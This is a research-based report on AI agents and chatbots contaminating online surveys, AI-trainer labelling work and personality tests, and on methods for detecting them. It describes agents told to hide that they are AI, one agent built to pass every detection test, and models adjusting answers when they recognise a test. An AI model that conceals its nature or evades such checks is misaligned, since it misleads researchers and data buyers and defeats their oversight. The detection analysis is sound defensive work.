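At the end of 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agents answered that they had used AI, although they occasionally named the wrong product. Many of the human participants suspected of using a chatbot had denied it. Claude also left comments in the optional feedback box six times, and some of these identified it as an AI agent.

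Westwood's program never admitted to being a model, so this openness depends heavily on the instructions. Xu and Malkin used one-sentence prompts and the products' default settings, and they note that users could tell an agent to lie. In the seven-platform study, ChatGPT Atlas, Manus and Perplexity's Comet completed the survey with fewer than 150 words of instructions, which told them not to admit to being AI. The study analysed only completed runs, so its results don't show how often these agents refused.

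A request not to use AI, and a question at the end about whether AI was used, could therefore catch a worker who simply tells a browser agent to do the survey. They won't catch a worker who makes more effort to avoid detection. Agents released since February may also behave differently.

### Testing for human mistakes

Researchers have usually tried to catch programs with tasks that people find easy and software finds hard, but such tasks are running out. In the *Nature* comment *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026) instead propose tests that exploit the limits of human reasoning. A respondent who never made typical human mistakes would look suspicious.

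Westwood's results give some support to the idea that unusually accurate answers can reveal an agent. His program named 74.8% of US state capitals correctly, which he considers unrealistically high for a typical person. But a single question of this kind is weak evidence about an individual. In a hypothetical survey, 1% of respondents are agents, and a trick question fools 70% of people and 5% of agents. Only about 3% of the respondents who avoid the mistake are agents, because far more people than agents avoid it.

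Someone who sees through one trick question is more likely to see through the next, so asking five such questions would help less than if people's mistakes were independent of each other. With independent mistakes, only 0.24% of people would avoid all five (0.3⁵), compared with 77% of agents (0.95⁵), and about three-quarters of the respondents with a perfect record would be agents. In practice, far more people would have perfect records. The people wrongly flagged as agents would most often be careful and well-educated, and these are the people a requester looking for good raters most needs to keep.

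The other weakness is that a model can make mistakes on purpose. Westwood's personas with a postgraduate degree got 95.5% of the state capitals right, while those who had not finished high school got 30.0%. When he set tasks that are easy for a model and very hard for most people, such as writing computer code in FORTRAN, the program declined 97.7% of the time. An agent would still have to make the same mistakes as people, and about as often, which is harder than declining a task. But published research on human error would be a good guide for its builder.

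The seven-platform study shows that detection depends heavily on keeping the tests secret. One expert, who received full details of the detection tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never caught. It took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey to earn a fee of $1. Westwood put the cost of his own, simpler program at about five cents for a survey paying $1.50. At present, an agent built to pass known tests loses money, and one that is cheap to run would probably fail them.

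That gap will narrow as models get cheaper, so the researchers advise colleagues to vary the tests and keep inventing new ones. Keeping tests secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the problem, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' own countermeasures against someone actively trying to defeat them.

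## Paid AI trainers who pass their labelling to chatbots

In June 2026, New Scientist published interviews with paid AI trainers who had chatbots do some of their work. HuffPost Greece describes the interviews in detail. The trainers work for labelling firms, which recruit people to chat with models, write test material and judge answers, and sell the results to AI developers.

### What the trainers admitted

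The magazine gave its interviewees false names. One of them, Alice, uses ChatGPT for training tasks and calls the practice very widespread. She said every firm she had worked for had clear instructions about it and plainly tried to catch people, but she doubts they can stop it. She tells the chatbot to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. She says only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, according to passages from the English article reposted by Infrapink, a forum user.

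Bob worked for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. He used AI against the rules, and Outlier then promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He said managers wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. A program called Hubstaff took screenshots of workers' desktops at random moments, and Bob searched them for chatbots in other tabs or minimised windows. Some workers had desktop folders with names that made their AI use obvious.

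Random screenshots are more likely to catch a worker who uses a chatbot regularly than one who uses it once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is visible for 5% of a worker's time and the program takes six screenshots an hour. The chance of catching it is about 26% in an hour and nearly 100% over a 20-hour week. Somebody would still have to look through 120 screenshots per worker, and none of them would show a chatbot used on a phone.

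Carol began by asking a model to check her finished work against the project's guidelines, because she was terrified of losing her income. After that, she found it easier to run everything through a model. Many of her current projects require invented scenarios, so she uses one model to help with the scenario and another to help with the accompanying files. She feels somewhat guilty about it, but Alice doesn't and blames firms that pay starvation wages and end projects without warning.

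Some evidence supports her complaint about pay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that one Outlier worker in Germany effectively earned $7 an hour, which is below the legal minimum there. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes a study of 35 European Outlier workers who earned an average of 1,214 euros a month on the platform. Individual incomes ranged from about 100 to over 4,000 euros, and many of the workers depended on the platform for most of their income. But pay may not be the only reason trainers use chatbots. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who lost a job on an OpenAI project said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the work.

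These accounts aren't enough to estimate what share of trainers use chatbots this way. New Scientist sought out people with something to admit, and Alice's "very widespread" is an impression. One of Cox's interviewees said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands. If 50 people out of 5,000 lost their jobs, that would seem like a lot to their colleagues but would be only 1%. The number of dismissals also depends on how hard a firm looks for chatbot use and how often it accuses the wrong person.

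### The firms' rules

Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. All three said that reviewers, who check other contractors' work, are not allowed to use AI. According to one document, the ban covers Grammarly and machine translation. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

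The same document forbids reviewers to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that detectors are unreliable. Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. They may not tell a suspect which signs they noticed, since that would help people hide their AI use. This is sensible for detection, but it leaves a wrongly accused worker with nothing specific to answer.

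Scale AI seems to have taken a different view of detectors, at least for a time. Futurism cites a report in Inc. magazine that contributors to a programme for Google submitted so much AI-generated material that supervisors were advised to check it with a detector called ZeroGPT. A Scale AI spokesperson said the report was full of inaccuracies.

### Entry tests and borrowed accounts

There seems to be no well-documented public case of someone using a chatbot to pass a labelling firm's written entry test. The nearest evidence comes from freelancing platforms. hCaptcha, which sells bot detection, tested screening questions and concluded that bidders have an incentive to use generative AI because few buyers write questions that resist it. The company profits from this worry, and bidding for a freelance job differs from taking a rater qualification test.

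Some firms have moved away from written tests. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, applicants to firms such as Mercor face a video interview run by an AI avatar. Mercor claims to accept 1–2% of applicants, and people on Reddit share advice on how to pass the interview.

Even an honest test result may belong to someone other than the person doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp offering to sell or share verified accounts at Outlier, Prolific and similar companies. Some of the offers were frauds, and one seller took the reporters' money and kept asking for more. But several people in Kenya said they worked on someone else's account and split the pay, and one showed a Canadian account as proof. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.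 It did not say directly whether it can be certain who performs a task.

### Why a detector can't judge a click

When a rater clicks on the better of two answers, the click contains no text for a tool like GPTZero to examine and at most one bit of information. Suppose that 10% of raters use a chatbot, and that on one comparison the chatbot would pick answer A 70% of the time and people would pick it 60% of the time. If a rater picks A, the probability that the rater used the chatbot rises from 10% to 11.5%.

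Outlier asks raters to say which of two answers is better and then justify the choice, according to general instructions quoted by La Nación. A detector could check the justification, but its result couldn't show whether the rater or a chatbot made the choice. A rater might decide alone and have a chatbot write the reasons, or copy the chatbot's decision and write the reasons by hand.

A requester can look for chatbot use by running hundreds of items through a chatbot and counting how often each worker's labels match its output. But a careful worker will often match a good model too. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model blends in with human raters by replacing one rater at a time with the model and measuring the change in the group's agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's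 kappa does but can also handle more than two raters.

On film ratings from the MovieLens 100K dataset, the swap changed alpha so little that the model counted as statistically equivalent to a human rater (p = 0.004). The test did not establish equivalence on a second dataset, from the political fact-checking site PolitiFact (p = 0.155). In an equivalence test, a small p-value is evidence that two things are alike, so the PolitiFact result leaves open whether the model differs from a human rater on that dataset.

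### Checking workers against each other

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) compares workers with one another and with a model. It uses a form of peer prediction, which scores workers by how well their answers predict other workers' answers and therefore doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

If a chatbot labels ten comments toxic, people who read them may find that a few are harmless jokes, and they will tend to pick the same few because they noticed the same things. Their answers therefore remain correlated even after the requester accounts for the chatbot's label. A worker who copied the chatbot adds little information beyond that label.

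To calculate the score, the requester first has a model label the questions, and then groups together all the questions with the same label *k*. Let *a* be the worker's answer to one of these questions, *b* a peer's answer to the same question, and *b′* the peer's answer to a question drawn at random from the group. The score is

*S* = *T*(*a*, *b*, *k*) − *T*(*a*, *b′*, *k*)

averaged over many draws, with each group weighted by how common its label is. *T* is 1 if the two answers count as agreeing and 0 if they don't. To decide which pairs count, the method computes

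Δ(*h*, *l*, *k*) = P(*h* and *l* | *k*) − P(*h* | *k*) × P(*l* | *k*)

The first term is how often two workers answer *h* and *l* to the same question when the model's label is *k*. The second is how often that would happen if their answers were unrelated. *T* is 1 whenever Δ is positive. For yes-or-no labels, this normally means the two workers gave the same answer, but on a five-point scale a 3 and a 4 may also count as agreeing.

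In an invented example, a requester's model has labelled ten comments toxic. Ana and Ben read them all, and each calls four harmless. Three of those four are the same, so they agree on eight comments. If we instead compare each of Ana's answers with Ben's answer to a randomly chosen comment, they agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Cleo and Dan copy a chatbot that calls all ten toxic.

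| Pair | Agreement on the same comment | Agreement on random comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, both honest | 80% | 52% | 0.28 |
| Cleo, who copies, and Ben | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Cleo and Dan, who both copy | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Plain agreement would make the two copiers look like the best workers. Subtracting the agreement on random comments removes their advantage.

In practice, chatbots don't always give the same label. Suppose Cleo's chatbot calls one comment harmless, one of the four that Ben also called harmless. She then agrees with Ben 70% of the time on the same comment and 58% of the time on randomly paired comments, for a score of 0.12. Her score is no longer zero, but it is still well below Ana's 0.28.

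The method can also detect bad raters who don't use chatbots. One contractor told Cox that, to sabotage the training, they chose either a random answer or the worst one. Random choices score about zero, and a rater who reliably prefers what others reject would score below zero.

### What the method assumes

Peer prediction needs several workers to answer the same questions, so it can't score workers on a project where only one rater sees each item. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also assume that the questions are similar and the workers interchangeable. The second assumption fits subjective labels poorly, because a sincere rater whose background differs from the others' may agree with them less and score like a cheater.

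The requester's model also has to resemble the one the cheaters use. Write *X* for a worker's own considered answer, *Z* for the requester's model label, and *Zᵢ* and *Zⱼ* for the labels that two workers' chatbots give. The method needs

*I*(*Xᵢ*; *Xⱼ* | *Z*) > max{ *I*(*Zᵢ*; *Zⱼ* | *Z*), *I*(*Zᵢ*; *Xⱼ* | *Z*) }

where *I* is the sum of the absolute values of Δ over all pairs of answers, weighted by how common each label *Z* is. For honest workers this is twice their expected score, or 0.56 for Ana and Ben. In words, two honest workers must have more in common, once we know the model's label, than two copiers do or than a copier and an honest worker do.

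That condition is enough only if workers do not combine their own judgment with the chatbot's, so that on each question they either answer sincerely or submit something uninformed by their own judgment, such as a copied label or a random click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues call these "naive" strategies. A worker could instead form an opinion, look at the chatbot's answer, and report "toxic" if either one is "toxic". To rule out any gain from combining the two, the requester's label would have to account for nearly all of the correlation that the chatbots create.

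Carol started by doing the work herself and having a model check it, which mixes her judgment with the model's. A rater who changes a 3 to a 4 after asking ChatGPT does the same. Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider such mixing impractical and closer to malice than to laziness, but Carol's account suggests otherwise, because most people would call what she did careful rather than malicious.

### The method on real labels

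Zhang, Pang and colleagues tried the method on two existing sets of labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, raters from Prolific had compared pairs of chatbot answers on a scale from 0 to 4, with two ordinary raters and two experts for each of the 10,461 comparisons.

To test the assumptions, the researchers first had five language models label the same items three times each. Copied labels stayed correlated with one another and with human labels even after conditioning on labels the requester got from the same model, so the stronger condition failed. The weaker condition generally held when both used the same model. For example, GPT-4's labels had more in common with a human rater's labels than two experts' labels had with each other, but after conditioning on a separate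 set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels had more in common. When the requester and the copier used different models, much more of the copied labels' correlation often remained after conditioning.

The researchers then replaced some of the real workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common label nine times out of ten. The table shows the average AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

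| Labels | Plain agreement | Peer prediction without the model's label | Peer prediction with the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preference between answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Knowing the model's label hardly helped with the social media comments, where the older peer prediction method already did well. It helped a great deal with preference data, which developers use to train chatbots. It also made bad results less likely. In the worst tenth of the preference trials, the older method's AUC was 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.77 or lower for the new method.

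An AUC of 0.85 is still too low to justify firing people. If the scores of honest workers and cheaters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest workers catches about 43% of cheaters. In a pool of 900 honest workers and 100 cheaters, it would flag about 43 cheaters and 45 honest workers. The score would be more useful for deciding whose work to examine, or whether to trust a whole dataset.

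The cheaters were also simulated, and they copied every answer from a model that the requester could match. Real raters may use any of a dozen chatbots and switch between them. Some of the original workers may have been cheating as well, which would make the method look worse than it is. The five models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. Newer models might capture more of what human raters notice, which would shrink the gap that the method relies on.

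### Five raters and one chatbot

Requesters often give each item to several raters and take the majority answer, so that one person's mistake doesn't matter. This works less well when the mistakes have a common source. If each of five raters independently uses the same model with probability 30%, the probability that at least three of them do is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

The model's users then form a majority on about 16% of items. The 30% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate among raters at labelling firms, and the result is very sensitive to it:

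| Each rater's chance of using the model | At least one of five uses it | At least three use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |

The ChatGPT histories showed copying in 1% of Prolific submissions in general. At that rate, a panel of five would almost never have a majority of copiers.

Raters who copy a model's answers can change a panel's majority vote even when they are a minority, because some honest raters will agree with the model anyway. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain comment toxic and the model calls it harmless. A panel of five honest raters would label it harmless 32% of the time. If each rater has a 30% chance of copying the model, the probability that a rater says "harmless" rises from 0.4 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the panel labels the comment harmless 65% of the time.

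The calculation also assumes that raters decide independently whether to use a chatbot. If the same 30% came from batches in which everybody used one, chatbot answers would decide the result in 30% of the panels, and adding more raters from the same batch wouldn't help.

### What a system learns from a chatbot's labels

Preference data may have only one rater per comparison, with no majority vote to protect it. The second model, which learns to predict raters' choices, therefore learns the mixture. Let *h* be the share of people who prefer answer A, *m* the share of the time that the chatbot picks A, and *c* the share of comparisons that the chatbot made. The training data then favour A with probability

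(1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *m*

If 70% of people prefer A, the chatbot always picks B, and 30% of raters (*c*) use the chatbot, A gets 49% of the votes. The second model then learns that B is very slightly better, although most people prefer A. A consistent bias like this can reverse a majority preference, while random clicks only weaken it. If the same 30% of raters had clicked at random, A would still have won with 64%.

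Language models have consistent biases on some subjective tasks. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, had 321 people from Prolific judge how much distress the people who wrote 1,198 Reddit posts were in. They compared several models' judgments with those of people who shared the identity of the community where each post appeared, such as veterans or mothers. When those people saw little or no distress, open-weight models, which anyone can download, agreed with them only 31–44% of the time, mostly because the models overestimated the distress. Outsiders who read the posts without knowing the community overestimated it in 18% of cases and underestimated it in 19%. The models' errors lean one way, so they don't cancel out in a large dataset as the outsiders' errors tend to.

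GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also inflated the mild cases, but Claude Opus 4's ratings were more cautious. The researchers had selected most of the posts for signs of distress, which they say could exaggerate the models' tendency to overestimate.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues cite studies in which models labelled text more accurately or consistently than people did, and a developer who wants model labels can buy them openly for much less than human ones. Passing the work to a chatbot does the most harm when the developer wants people to correct the model. Cox reports that contractors on one OpenAI project rate ChatGPT's answers partly on whether they are too sycophantic. If a rater has ChatGPT do this and it fails to detect the flattery in an answer, it will approve the answer, and the approval will enter the training data as a human's.

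Press coverage of these cases often mentions model collapse, in which models that train on AI-generated text get steadily worse. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites a paper in Nature which found that indiscriminate training on such text can strip out information that was in the original data. Sampling is one way this happens. If 1% of human texts use a certain expression, a sample of 100 texts will contain none of them 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample without the expression can't learn it from that sample, and a later model can't learn it from the first model's output.

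Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that complete collapse is the worst case and probably isn't happening in the real world. He said that even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. The reason is that human data keep putting back what the models lose. But preventing collapse is a low bar. Suppose each generation of models halves how often a rare expression appears, and 10% of every new training set is human. The expression's frequency then settles at the value *x* for which

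*x* = 0.1 × *s* + 0.9 × *x*/2

where *s* is its frequency in human writing. This gives *x* = 0.18 × *s*, so the expression survives but is less than a fifth as common as it should be. With 90% human data it would settle at 95% of its original frequency.

Lee's 10% figure also can't be applied to preference labels, where a single round of training is enough to cause the damage. If 90% of the comparisons came from a chatbot that always chose B, the data would favour B by nine to one even if every human rater chose A.

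## Chatbots answering personality tests

A labelling firm that wants honest raters might give applicants a personality test, but applicants can have a chatbot answer it, just as they can have one do the work. They may paste in the questions and copy the answers, or describe the job and ask for answers that would get them hired. Researchers have studied these two situations separately, and the chatbot's answers usually produce a flattering score even when the prompt doesn't mention the job.

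### The score without any request to look good

Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave the Big Five Inventory, a standard questionnaire with 44 items, to three OpenAI models. Each model completed it 20 times, rating every item from 1 to 5. The table shows mean scores with standard deviations in brackets, next to published figures for people:

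| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5's distance from the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.58 (0.12) | 4.68 (0.25) | 4.69 (0.17) | +1.08 human SDs |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.06 (0.12) | 4.12 (0.32) | 4.69 (0.16) | +1.56 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.78 (0.11) | 3.15 (0.28) | 3.10 (0.37) | −0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.24 (0.13) | 4.27 (0.32) | 4.27 (0.18) | +0.85 |
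| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 1.96 (0.20) | 1.98 (0.39) | 2.11 (0.21) | −1.06 |

If people's scores follow a bell curve, GPT-5 scores higher than about 94% of people on conscientiousness and about 80% on agreeableness. Its extraversion score is average, so it doesn't just give the best-looking answer to every question. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, but Sakai and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly changed the average scores.

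Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, found a similar profile in seven older models from four developers. On the scales the models answered consistently enough to score, they mostly came out as agreeable and conscientious. They scored low on Machiavellianism, the tendency to manipulate others.

There is much less evidence on the HEXACO trait of honesty-humility. Bodroža and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 scored somewhat higher on it than people do, but GPT-3 is now several generations old. They also cite mixed results on socially aversive traits such as psychopathy, on which some early models scored higher than people. Current models probably score high on honesty-humility by default, given how agreeable they look on other tests, but this is a guess because agreeableness and honesty-humility only partly overlap.

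A high score doesn't mean the model behaves accordingly. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ask whether inventories developed for people apply to language models. Sakai and colleagues have some relevant evidence. They also had their three models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. All three models cooperated more when the prompt included their own questionnaire scores. If the scores had already described the models' behaviour, including them should have made little difference.

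### Why a whole questionnaire gets better answers

Presenting many questions together seems to be enough to make a model's answers more flattering. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes. They opened a new session for each batch so the model couldn't see questions from earlier batches.

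When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, all five of its trait scores were between 2.87 and 3.64 on a five-point scale. When it answered 20 at a time, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, which would move a person from the median to about the 88th percentile.

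All eight models shifted in the desirable direction. Between batches of one and batches of ten, the shift ranged from 0.18 human standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. The larger or newer model in each family shifted more. Llama 3 shifted by 0.98, compared with 0.18 for Llama 2, and Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise a personality test and adjust their answers to it. Given only five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as coming from a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to single questions shifted about as much as they did with five questions in a batch.

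Part of the result may have a more mundane explanation. GPT-4's scores on single questions were all fairly close to 3, the neutral answer, perhaps because one question gives a model little context. Additional questions might then just move its answers away from the middle, towards the agreeable manner that its developer trained into it. The experiment with the announcement is the best evidence that recognising a test affects the answers, because GPT-4 saw no additional questions, but it doesn't explain why recognition should make them flattering.

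Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models simply agreed more when they saw more questions, a habit psychologists call acquiescence. They reworded every statement as a negation, so that agreeing with it lowered the trait score. A model that only agreed more would then have scored lower on conscientiousness and openness. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, but by about 0.4 points instead of 0.8. Negating the statements was the only change that clearly reduced the shift. Paraphrasing them and shuffling their order made little difference, so the models probably weren't repeating memorised answers.

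The same pattern appears outside personality tests. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), four models completed questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle while playing a random member of the public. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the model saw all the items together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27. One of the two exceptions was the same model's drinking score, which got worse.

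Even when given the whole questionnaire at once, all four models scored higher for depression than the average person, who scores about 3. A shift towards desirable answers therefore doesn't guarantee a better score than average. O'Malley cautions that his design can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a more clinical tone. This hardly matters to an employer, because an applicant who pastes in the whole test will get the more flattering answers whatever the cause.

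### Less variety than among people

The standard deviations in the table were between 0.11 and 0.39 for the models and between 0.66 and 0.90 for people. This comparison needs care because the human figures measure differences between people, while each model figure measures variation across 20 runs of the same model. One person who took the test 20 times would also give similar answers. But if many applicants paste the same test into the same chatbot, their scores should vary about as little as those repeated runs, even if the applicants are very different.

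A prompt can ask the model to answer as a particular person. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared 111 Italian students with GPT-4-turbo on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. In one set of 150 runs, the model answered as an Italian university student. In another 150, it received a specific student's age, gender, field of study, housing and work situation. Answers in the first set covered a narrow part of the scale, with almost no variation on several items. Adding personal details increased the variation, but it remained below the students' level.

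Both sets of runs scored higher than the students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness but lower on conscientiousness. The lower conscientiousness score is an exception to the flattering pattern and may reflect a stereotype of students. The role a model plays can evidently outweigh its usual profile.

Carpi and De Vincenzo also looked at how the traits were correlated. Among the students, for example, more neurotic people tended to be less extraverted. The model reproduced these relationships poorly. Its pattern of correlations correlated with the students' pattern at only 0.37 in plain runs and 0.08 in runs with personal details. Five traits give only ten correlations to compare, so both figures are very uncertain and don't establish that the details made the match worse.

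Richer background material seems to make simulated personality data vary more like human data. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025) describes a method based on structured interviews that had this effect, so low variety is the models' default rather than a fixed limit.

The lack of variety also makes some published effects look very large. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell by 11.9 points, which is a d of 8.1 if we divide by the spread between runs but 3.4 if we use the spread between people. The spread between people is the relevant one for an employer who ranks applicants against one another.

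### Asking a model for a good score

A respondent who wants to fake a trait consistently has to know how answers to different items correlate. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus predicted these correlations better than most laypeople and academic experts did. This ability would help a model give coherent answers on a test it had never seen.

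Phillips and Robie (2023), in *Can a computer outfake a human?*, compared four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper) with students they had told to fake their answers for the same job. They used two personality tests. In one, respondents judge each description by itself. The other is a forced-choice test, which is harder to fake, and in it respondents choose between descriptions that look about equally good.

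Most of the chatbots did at least as well as the students on the easier test, but most had more trouble with the forced-choice test. GPT-4 was the best on both. In an article for their university, Phillips and Robie report that it faked better than 99.6% of the students on the easier test and 91.8% on the forced-choice test. If the students' scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 scored about 2.7 and 1.4 standard deviations above the average for the students, who were also trying to fake.

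*Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from the test publisher Hogrefe, adds that when the researchers reset the model before each item, its answers fitted the job less closely. In a second study by Phillips and Robie, which used whole phrases, the models did worse on traits such as integrity. Hogrefe suggests that the training data contain less about such traits. The models may also have had less room to beat the students, because most people can tell which answer about stealing looks better. Either way, the result isn't good evidence that integrity tests are safe, especially as the models in the study are now old.

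People did better in a later comparison, *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?* (Robie, Phillips and colleagues, 2025). In each of two experiments, 100 working adults from Prolific and 100 runs of ChatGPT took a personality test while trying to look good for a specific job. Without coaching, ChatGPT could raise some of the relevant scores but did not consistently beat the adults.

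The result may differ because working adults have more experience of job applications than students do. The traits and tests may also have mattered. A few of the adults might have asked a chatbot themselves, but at the 1% rate found in workers' ChatGPT histories, that would be about one person in each group of 100. The 100 runs are also less informative than 100 people would be, because they give a precise estimate of how one model responds to one set of instructions but little information about other models.

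More recent models can change their scores on request. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known trait levels and answered the same Big Five questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression.

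With ordinary ratings, the second instruction shifted every model's scores on all five traits in the desirable direction. Okada and colleagues describe the effects as similar in size to those in studies of people told to fake. They didn't test any people themselves, so we can't tell whether these models would do better than people at the same task.

Their effect size also differs from the human standard deviations that Salecha and colleagues used. For each trait, they calculated

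effect size = average change / standard deviation of the changes

The effect size can be large even when the change is modest, as long as every invented person changes by about the same amount. If scores rise by 0.5 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is 2. A large value therefore shows that the change was consistent, but the change may not move an applicant far up a ranking.

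### How forced choice makes faking harder

Okada and colleagues also gave the models the same statements in pairs. Here is one of the pairs:

- "Treat all people equally" (agreeableness)
- "Complete tasks successfully" (conscientiousness)

Both statements received the highest possible desirability rating, 9 out of 9. On a rating scale, an applicant can strongly agree with both and score higher on both traits. When the statements are paired, the applicant has to choose which describes them more accurately, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on the other.

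A simplified version of the scoring model shows why this works. Let *A* and *C* be the levels of agreeableness and conscientiousness that a respondent presents, in standard deviations from the average. If the two statements reflect their traits equally strongly and have equal appeal, the probability of choosing "Complete tasks successfully" is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = (*C* − *A*) / √2

Only the difference between the two traits affects how often an applicant chooses each statement. An applicant whose true traits are *A* = 1 and *C* = 0 chooses the statement about tasks 33% of the time. If they exaggerate both traits by 1.5, the difference stays the same, so they still choose it 33% of the time.

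The exaggeration doesn't cancel out if the applicant exaggerates one trait more than the other. An applicant who adds 2 to conscientiousness and 1 to agreeableness will choose the statement about tasks 50% of the time. Applicants can exaggerate unequally when the test designer has matched the statements for how good they look in general but a particular job favours one of them. This may explain how GPT-4, which had a job description, could still beat most students on a forced-choice test.

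Okada and colleagues used 30 pairs of statements, each matched to within 0.18 points in desirability on the nine-point scale. The models answered on a seven-point scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate". For every model, the instruction to look good had much less effect than with ordinary ratings. The effect size typically fell from above 0.5 to below it, although some models still shifted noticeably.

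GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings, and both were among the nine models tested. The pairs therefore matched those two models' judgments especially well, which may have made the format look more effective than it would with ratings from people. This is probably a minor problem, since the two models' ratings of 100 adjectives correlated at .95 with human ratings.

Forced choice also made the honest scores somewhat less accurate. Okada and colleagues knew what traits each invented person should have, so they correlated the estimated scores with the intended ones. The correlations were generally lower with forced choice than with ordinary ratings, though most were above .50. Some of the loss may come from having fewer answers, because 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons.

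A more basic limit is that the format hides much of the real difference between someone who is good all round and someone who is average, for the same reason that it hides exaggeration. Each of the 30 pairs contains either two statements that point to good traits or two that point to bad ones. In the formula above, an applicant with *A* = 2 and *C* = 2 makes the same choices as one with *A* = 0 and *C* = 0. A firm that used such a test to find honest raters might learn mostly whether an applicant is more honest than they are sociable or organised.

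Scoring the test by counting choices would make this worse. If each of the 30 choices earns a point for one trait, everyone gets 30 points in total, and nobody can score high on every trait. Okada and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to all the comparisons. The model uses differences in how strongly the statements reflect their traits, but these differences can only partly restore the missing information.

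Another advantage of forced choice is that a respondent can't agree with contradictory statements. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested six models in both formats, asking how well each statement fitted their nature as an AI. For the seven-point rating scale, the researchers compared each trait's score from positively worded items with its score from reversed ones. The two should be about equal, but they differed by an average of 1.9 points in GPT-4o, 2.3 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 4.7 out of a possible 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Llama therefore often gave similar ratings to statements with opposite meanings.

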